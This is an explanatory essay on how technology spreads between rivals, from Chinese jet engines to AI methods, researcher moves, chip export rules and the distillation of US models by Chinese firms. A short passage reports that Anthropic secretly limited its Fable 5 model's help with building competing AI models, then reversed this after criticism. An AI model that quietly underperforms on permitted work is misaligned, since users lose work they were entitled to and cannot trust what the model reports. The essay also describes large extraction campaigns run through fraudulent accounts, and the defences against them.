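Complexity matters because the number of possible conflicts between parts grows faster than the number of parts. A machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could interfere with each other, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 parts and 499,500 for 1,000. Adding parts also makes reliability harder to achieve. If a machine needs all of its 1,000 parts and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the machine works only about 37 percent of the time. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019),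 Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

Stolen plans help only partly with these problems, because they rarely record every failure that led to the final design. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli cite former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who argue that tacit knowledge can hardly be stolen because it cannot be written down.

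Complexity may not be the only reason for China's slow progress. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that export controls and intellectual property law also keep China from obtaining the technology and industrial tools it needs. Governments would have less reason to sign treaties against the spread of weapons if the technology were too hard to copy. The article also says Gilli and Gilli pay too little attention to the arms trade, which lets countries buy weapons they can't make.

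This objection weakens the claim that complexity alone protects the leader, but not the evidence that copying is slow. China bought Russian fighter engines for decades and could examine them freely, yet needed many years to make a reliable engine of similar performance. Controls probably make complexity a bigger obstacle, because a country that can't buy a missing tool or alloy must develop that too.

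China has made progress since Gilli and Gilli wrote. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and the early ones used Russian engines. In 2021, China displayed J-20s with Chinese WS-10 engines, and by 2023 it was flight-testing the more powerful WS-15. Outsiders know little about how long these engines last between overhauls, a weakness of earlier Chinese engines. If the WS-15 proves as good as the F-22's engine, China will have taken about two decades to match it, and American manufacturers have kept improving their engines.

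## How methods pass between AI developers

Techniques for building AI systems pass quickly between developers through papers, released models, staff who change jobs, gossip and occasionally theft. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model on several tests, although OpenAI had kept its method secret. By contrast, China spent decades trying to match foreign jet engines that its engineers could take apart. The computer chips needed to use AI techniques are much harder to get than the techniques.

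Developers make a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its answers are good. This takes data, know-how and an enormous amount of calculation, called compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build and run. It cites an estimate that such insights halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

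### What developers publish

In 2017, Google researchers published the full design of the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year.

Leading developers have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size, training data and compute, though the company did not release the weights. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these details, citing competition and safety. Google disclosed the size of its PaLM model in 2022 but not that of PaLM 2 a year later. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

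Outsiders learn much less about the leading laboratories' advances from papers than they did in 2020. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that these laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. This is slightly overstated, because an embargo only delays a paper.

AI developers learn more from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The files show a model's exact design, and DeepSeek and some other developers also publish papers explaining how they trained their models, though they usually keep the training data secret. OpenAI and Google can read these papers too, so open releases help the leaders as well as those trying to catch up.

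### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. But it kept the algorithm and the training problems secret, and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

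Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked but had to work out the method themselves. Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI was grading each step of the reasoning, or searching through branching lines of thought as a chess program does. DeepSeek tried both and reported that it couldn't get either to work well. It succeeded with a simpler method, in which it gave its model math and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, let it attempt each problem several times, and rewarded correct final answers.

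The algorithm gives each attempt a score

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times, and four correct attempts earn 1 while the rest earn 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempts.

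DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. DeepSeek was already doing similar research, and Mansfield's evidence would suggest that such rivals are the most dangerous.

DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper, on 20 January 2025. The developers reported these scores:

| Test | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 version | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 |
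|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 85.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. It was much better at mathematics than o1-preview and about as good as the version of o1 that OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. In November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, DeepSeek had already shown a preliminary model that it said matched o1-preview in mathematics. On the science questions, however, R1 had still not caught up with o1-preview.

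All of these lags start from a public release. OpenAI had been working on the approach since at least November 2023, when news of a project called Q* leaked, so it may have known the method was promising about 14 months before its competitors did.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, Anson Ho cites estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and o1 about 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as many. Epoch AI's figure for o1 is a guess that assumes OpenAI started from its earlier model GPT-4o and needed little extra compute to teach it to reason.

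Most of the compute behind R1 went into DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model it was built on. DeepSeek later said the additional reasoning training cost about $294,000. It reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Analysts have estimated that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A company without that hardware would have had much more trouble finding the method, even though it was cheap to use once DeepSeek had found it.

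Besides DeepSeek, Alibaba released a reasoning model in November 2024 and Google released one in December. It would be surprising if all three had relied on stolen details. OpenAI's public demonstration gave each company a good reason to put more people and chips into an idea that had looked like one option among many.

### AlphaFold 2

An earlier case shows how far an academic group could get with less. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. On 30 November 2020, the organisers of an international contest announced that it had won by a wide margin. DeepMind gave a talk on the method at the contest's conference but did not publish a full paper or the code until 15 July 2021.

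The talk described the network's main components. The network compared a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, tracked which parts of the protein were likely to be close together, and produced a three-dimensional structure directly. Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington had to work out how to connect and train these components. Their model, RoseTTAFold, passed information back and forth between the sequence, the distances and the structure.

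David Baker's group posted a paper on RoseTTAFold in mid-June 2021, six and a half months after the CASP14 protein structure prediction contest. RoseTTAFold was more accurate than every method from the contest except AlphaFold 2, which it didn't quite match. The next year, the OpenFold project retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch to about the same accuracy as the original. OpenFold could work from DeepMind's paper and code, which DeepMind had not yet released when Baker's group built RoseTTAFold.

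DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on specialised chips that it considered equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors. The processors used by Baker's group had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so the group trained on pieces of them. This may account for part of the difference in accuracy.

Baker's group had also come second in the contest and had worked on protein structure for decades, advantages that most academic teams would lack. The roughly 170,000 known structures that DeepMind used for training were in a public database. Many companies now train language models on data they don't share, so a similar group today might find the same task harder.

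### Researchers who change employer

Many AI researchers have worked for more than one leading developer. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies are based in California, which does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports several moves in 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, left Google for Anthropic. According to The Information, Lilian Weng rejoined OpenAI, becoming the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple is suing, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

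These examples show that people often change employers, but not how much their new employers learn from them. A researcher who is not allowed to reveal a former employer's code can still avoid experiments that failed there. Knowing what failed is valuable because researchers rarely publish unsuccessful experiments, and a court would struggle to distinguish that knowledge from good judgement.

Most moves by researchers also seem to favour companies that are already strong. Ho reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some staff leave OpenAI for smaller companies, such as Mistral AI in France, but academics and researchers at small companies also move to larger ones.

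Information also spreads between people who stay in their jobs. Aschenbrenner described researchers in San Francisco discussing technical secrets at parties. Theft is harder to measure because successful thieves keep it secret. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury later convicted him. The files mostly concerned Google's chips and the software for running its supercomputers, so they would have been of limited use to a company that couldn't manufacture the chips.

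### How much an insider knows

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, published in May 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate how much insiders still know that outsiders don't. They compare the information from a job at a leading AI company with that from a crystal ball showing what Buck would know as an outsider some number of months later. Buck's median guess is that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed what he would know 2.5 months later.

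Buck reached this figure by considering what insiders know about safety work, new models' abilities and algorithms. The median estimate among company employees he asked was similar, but he did not conduct a proper survey. He is an unusually well-informed outsider who regularly talks to company researchers and sometimes hears what sound like important trade secrets, so most people would need to see further into the future than he would to know what insiders know.

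The estimate concerns information that would help make AI safe, so it may be a poor guide to what a competitor would value. Buck considers algorithms the least important kind of inside knowledge for safety. A safety researcher might learn almost nothing from a trick that halved the cost of training, but a rival would value it highly.

Some secrets have lasted longer than 2.5 months. Buck notes that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about o1's method. If so, a leading developer's staff can misjudge how far its ideas have spread.

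DeepMind's 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model showed the public how large a model to build with a given amount of compute. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this, according to Buck.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than models

The main lesson of the Chinchilla paper, that a model should be trained on about 20 word fragments for every parameter, fits in one sentence. A company can keep a model's weights, which are a very large file, on a few guarded servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight exists in code, documents, messages and the memories of everyone who works with it. They found no strong relationship between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop thought that an insight as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

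A stolen model works immediately but will soon be out of date, whereas a rival with the necessary chips, data and engineers can use a stolen insight to improve every model it builds afterwards.

The RAND report sets out five levels of protection, from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable governments. The first two levels consist mainly of good ordinary security and reduce productivity only slightly. At the third level, a company formally divides its secrets between groups, bans personal devices for AI research and monitors staff for signs of theft. Employees would notice these restrictions, but many defence contractors already work under similar ones.

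The two highest levels would change what it is like to be a researcher. At level four, a company would restrict employees' foreign travel, review their social media posts, and stop them from using AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At level five, employees could work on the most sensitive insights only in isolated buildings, possibly with living quarters on site. No one could have access to more than one of the most sensitive groups of secrets.

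Dividing knowledge in this way can work. The British scientists who returned from Los Alamos struggled partly because each had seen only some of the work. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, so dividing knowledge would slow the company's own research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate how much slower it would be. They consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, and only one listed expertise in AI research. The experts generally agreed that strong protection would be expensive but disagreed about whether it was worth the cost.

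Suppose that secrecy slowed a company's research by 10 percent. Work that could have taken about 10.8 months would then take a year, so the company would gain on its rivals only if its secrecy delayed them by more than 1.2 months. Aschenbrenner, who also uses 10 percent as an illustration, argues that a single company has little reason to accept such a loss while its American competitors don't, but that the United States would benefit if they all did.

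### Whether copying can make up for fewer chips

Compute doesn't spread between companies the way training methods do, because a chip can do only one company's calculations at a time. In Romer's terms, a training method is nonrival, meaning that many companies can use it at once, while compute is rival. DeepSeek's paper made its method available to every AI company, but they still needed chips to use it.

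Many companies trying to catch up have far fewer chips than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho argues that copying techniques probably can't offset a gap of that size, because the leaders can copy too.

His argument is easier to see with a simple formula. If C is a developer's compute and a is how much its techniques get out of each calculation, the leader's total advantage is

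(C₁ / C₂) × (a₁ / a₂),

where 1 is the leader and 2 is the follower. Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and techniques that are three times as efficient, so its total advantage is thirtyfold. If the follower copies all of the techniques, the advantage falls to tenfold. If the follower then invents something that doubles its efficiency, the advantage falls to fivefold, but it returns to tenfold once the leader copies the invention.

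Copying therefore helps the follower a great deal in this example, even though it never closes the gap. Without it, the follower would have faced a thirtyfold disadvantage. Ho argues that copying can't bring the follower level with the leader, but a leader could still gain a lot by keeping its techniques secret.

Ho also points out that copying takes time, since even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research. Developers with more chips can run more experiments, and Ho thinks this helps explain why OpenAI and Google produced so many of the major advances.

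R1 equalled o1 in mathematics with perhaps a tenth of the compute, which looks like a counterexample, but OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger successor, a month before R1 came out. Reasoning training was also an unusually large advance, so a company that adopted it early could build models that outperformed bigger ones without it. Ho accepts that another breakthrough like this might let a developer with few chips compete at the frontier.

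*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports him with a broader test. It separates the contributions of scale, shared techniques and proprietary techniques. Scale was the main reason for the best models' performance. Among smaller and cheaper models, shared and proprietary techniques contributed about equally to gains in efficiency. A company with good proprietary techniques but few chips should therefore find it easier to sell a good, cheap model than to build the best one.

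Figures collected by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, provide another check. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, which researchers estimate should put Chinese models about 13 months behind. The actual lag is about six and a half months. If each doubling of the compute gap adds the same number of months, that lag corresponds to only a fourfold gap. Chinese developers would then have made up the remaining factor of 4 by other means, mostly by training on the outputs of American models. This is a large gain but less than the tenfold gap in Ho's argument. The calculation is rough because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much any one developer can use.

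Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American laboratories' unpublished techniques could soon be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, unless they leaked. Chinese developers' lag of about six months suggests that they have not faced a disadvantage that large on top of their shortage of chips. But the lag doesn't show whether the secrets were less valuable than he predicted, or whether rivals stole or rediscovered them.

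### Chip limits in late 2026

Unlike a method, a chip can't be passed on in conversation, but a rival can buy, smuggle or rent one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will still provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, though this projection predates the latest restrictions.

The US government relaxed its limits on direct sales of AI chips to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the bureau's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips and let officials judge each application separately. From December 2025 through May 2026, the government approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million, according to Reuters' *US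 Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

In July, a US official told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, despite export approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying them, to protect its own chip industry.

Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to izvestia.kiev.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing Reuters. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not say why or whether it would resume them.

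Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them, then fly home with it. Renting had become the largest source of American compute for Chinese companies, and most of the rented chips were in Southeast Asia.

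For years, renting computing capacity seemed to be legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that supplying it fell outside its export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The bureau now maintains that its rules have prohibited the practice since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

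A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, with an exception for American companies that meet certain conditions.

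The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to do the 4 × 10²⁴ calculations that Epoch AI estimates for R1. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough compute from one unlicensed data centre to train a model of R1's size slowly, but not one nearly as large as the newest American models.

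The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one cluster across several buildings. Enforcement will depend on whether operators can discover who ultimately owns their customers. Operators that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

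## Copying an AI model through its outputs

A developer with too few chips can save computation by training its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Large AI companies routinely use it on their own models. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) gives Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models as an example. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a huge scale without permission.

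### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. The student's developer first chooses prompts that exercise the skills it wants the student to learn, such as finding bugs in software. It sends these prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. It then checks the answers, for instance by running the code or comparing a mathematical result with a known solution, and discards the bad ones. Finally, it trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

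The collection of outputs can be quite small. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

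Google researchers published the original form of distillation in 2015, for models that recognise images and speech. It uses the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer, as well as the answer it settles on. A language model calculates such probabilities each time it picks a word. Suppose that after "The soup was too", the teacher gives "hot" a probability of 60 percent, "salty" 30 percent and "thin" 10 percent. Training adjusts the student to reduce

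L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's. L is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match, so this one example teaches the student about all three words.

A competitor usually gets only the text. If the teacher wrote "hot", then p is 1 for that word and 0 for the others, and L becomes −ln q for "hot" alone. This example doesn't show that "salty" was half as likely. Training on text takes more data because the student would need to see many similar answers to learn that. But training on text works with any model whose answers the competitor can read.

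### Why selling access also sells training data

The answers an AI developer sells are also what a competitor needs to train its own model. This leaves the developer more exposed to copying than a tile maker, whose customers don't learn how to fire tiles by buying them. The developer can still keep its training methods secret, but a competitor may be able to reproduce some of the results without knowing the methods.

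A model's answer is also nonrival, like Romer's disk drive design. The developer charges for it once, and the buyer can use it to train many models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was the attraction for companies short of computing power.

Developers can't easily refuse to sell to distillers, because a single request from a distiller looks like any other customer's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Many customers might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

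PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude* concludes that the only way for a developer to stop distillation completely is to restrict who can use its model, which conflicts with selling it as a service.

### What the student learns

When DeepSeek released R1, it also released smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares their scores:

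| Model | Parameters used for each word fragment | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

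The largest student is smaller relative to its teacher, R1, than the table suggests. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only some of them at a time.

Even the smallest student solved most of the MATH problems, but it did badly on the science questions in GPQA. Each has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The student probably did worse on science because those questions require more factual knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models also tend to do worse on tests of recall.

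These scores don't measure how much the student models improved, because the Qwen models could already do some mathematics. In a study described by Hindustan Times, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised the small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

The computation saved by distillation depends heavily on the test used to measure it. Epoch AI found that models distilled from R1 needed several times less computation in the main stage of training to reach a given GPQA score, and at least a hundred times less to reach a given MATH score. Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, was suspicious of such a large difference and looked for broader evidence.

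Ho found two rough indications of how much compute distillation can save. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only part of its training. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. He tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

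Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and distillation lets it get four times as much out of each calculation. Its disadvantage falls from tenfold to 2.5-fold. The leader could copy a new training method to restore its lead, but it can't use distillation the same way because it has no stronger model to learn from.

Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the model it was trained to copy kept the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. To build a model that reasons well in many settings, a developer will probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning. Toner points out that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but doesn't give a competitor the original model, as stealing its weights would.

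### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, TechInformed reports. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at about 150,000 exchanges. In some of them, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

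Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, made much larger claims:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

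These add up to about 190 million exchanges. Hindustan Times describes them as more than 180 million messages in five months, but no company's figure covers all five months. DeepSeek collected about half as many exchanges as Moonshot in total, but more than three times as many per day if Moonshot was active throughout its three months.

Many of the exchanges may not have become training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, according to Anthropic. Moonshot allegedly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers the answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

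Outsiders can't check most of these claims. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies, but these records are private. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that is itself worried about distillation, says that nobody has independently verified the counts. Some Chinese models do identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence because they could have learned it from the large amount of Claude and ChatGPT text on the internet.

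Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute. The companies it accuses sell cheaper alternatives to Claude, and it has long supported American limits on chip exports to China. In its February post, it argued that Chinese progress owed a lot to distillation and so didn't prove that the limits had failed. In a later policy paper, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had stayed close to American ones by exploiting gaps in the export rules and distilling their models.

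Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, so its evidence doesn't rely on the accusers' records. Alibaba researchers, for example, described using OpenAI models in 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese. The review shows that Chinese companies and universities widely train models on American models' answers. It doesn't confirm the claims about fake accounts or Anthropic's totals, since researchers would be unlikely to describe a secret campaign in a paper.

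Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. American officials raised the subject at a meeting in Chengdu in July. One of them said the Chinese side was willing to act against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims in October.

Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers consider the practice unethical, because American developers built their own models on text they took from the internet for free. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026).

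### Defences and what they cost

Developers can make their models' outputs less useful for training other models by limiting access to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning is the most valuable part of the output because it shows the model being trained how to reach a solution. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic has made it harder to move the full version between accounts and conversations.

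Anthropic also uses automatic filters to look for extraction, bans suspicious accounts and asks some customers to prove their identity. Since 24 September, it has charged for some of the requests it refuses, so that distillers pay for failed attempts, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer tokens, or word fragments, of Claude's reasoning, which doesn't show that they collected fewer final answers. The evidence comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, which can count only the extraction Anthropic detects. Anthropic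 acknowledges it doesn't know how long the defences will work.

Epoch AI estimates that a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. A similar campaign that lost 90 percent of its data would still have 10 billion tokens, more than enough to train models like those distilled from R1, but a 99 percent loss would leave only 1 billion, less than the R1 estimate.

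Anthropic has lost revenue by defending Claude against distillation. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away "significant revenue" and trillions of tokens of traffic. Hindustan Times says Anthropic might give up about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, but the Tribune gives no percentage, so that figure is much less certain than the loss itself.

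The restrictions also cause problems for honest customers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks legitimate use less than 0.1 percent of the time. If that rate applies to individual requests, a customer who sends 100,000 a day could have up to 100 blocked, and might have to pay for some of them. Several developers also had to change their software to fit the new restrictions.

A related safeguard made some people trust Anthropic less. In June 2026, Anthropic secretly limited how well its new Fable 5 model helped with some work on building competing AI models. These limits were separate from its measures against distillation, which were visible to users. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Willison, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course after criticism that it was quietly downgrading requests.

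Distillers may also respond to one developer's defences by turning to another developer. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract Fable's skill at finding security flaws, gave up, and then tried an older Claude model and another American company's best model because their safeguards seemed weaker. Distillers can also buy saved conversations from companies that resell access to Claude. Anthropic says SenseTime did this, and banning SenseTime's own accounts wouldn't have stopped it.

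The most reliable defence is to withhold a model from the public. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which wasn't available to the general public. But a developer that withholds its best model loses most of the customers who would pay for it. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the copies much worse.

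### How far followers would fall back

Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Hindustan Times cites researchers who put Chinese AI three to six months behind the best American models. It also quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Center for Technology and Statecraft in Washington, that the gap could almost double without distillation. That would make it roughly six months to a year. The newspaper doesn't explain how Khan reached this figure. He helped create the American chip export controls, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in it.

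Khan's estimate is plausible. According to figures from 80,000 Hours, Chinese models are only about half as far behind as would be expected from China's shortage of compute. Ending distillation would double the lag if distillation explained the whole difference, or increase it by half if distillation explained half the difference.

Some American officials and researchers think distillation matters more. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind so consistently because their developers wait for each American release and then distil it. But a fairly stable gap in compute would also produce a steady lag, and Ho tentatively explains the lag this way.

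Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks several other factors are at least as important as distillation. For example, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1 predated o1's release, so DeepSeek can't have learned it from o1's answers.

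ByteDance may provide a better test. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because the technique could help it keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it hard to overtake them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, which suggests that distillation gives its rivals an advantage, at least in the short term. ByteDance's progress over the next few years should show whether a company can make up for not using distillation, though a smaller company without its large revenues from other businesses might find this much harder.

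### Law and government action in late 2026

Distillation is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers, with some exceptions, from using their models' answers to build competing models. A company that violates this rule is breaking a contract. Copyright probably offers the two developers little help, because American law protects only works with a human author.

A developer might also claim that distillation stole its trade secrets. Toner suggests that this claim could apply if a competitor used distillation to recreate the developer's training data. American trade-secret law generally allows a company to take apart a product it has bought and learn from it, so the claim would depend heavily on how the competitor got access. Anthropic says the operators of these account networks use fake identities and stolen credit cards, which would make the developer's case much stronger.

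The US government has focused on large, covert copying campaigns. War on the Rocks reports that in April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a memo that the services developers use to sell access to their models were an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property. In July, he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable.

That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to impose sanctions or add Chinese companies to the Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before exporting to them. When Reuters asked about distillation in November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements of this kind by officials.

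Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the government should punish the fraud but leave distillation alone. Any customer can turn answers into training data, so a ban would be impossible to enforce. If developers managed to make their models impossible to distil, two or three leading companies would benefit at the expense of everyone who builds on their work. His approach would still leave the leaders exposed to a competitor that obtained answers without fraud and broke only the terms of service.

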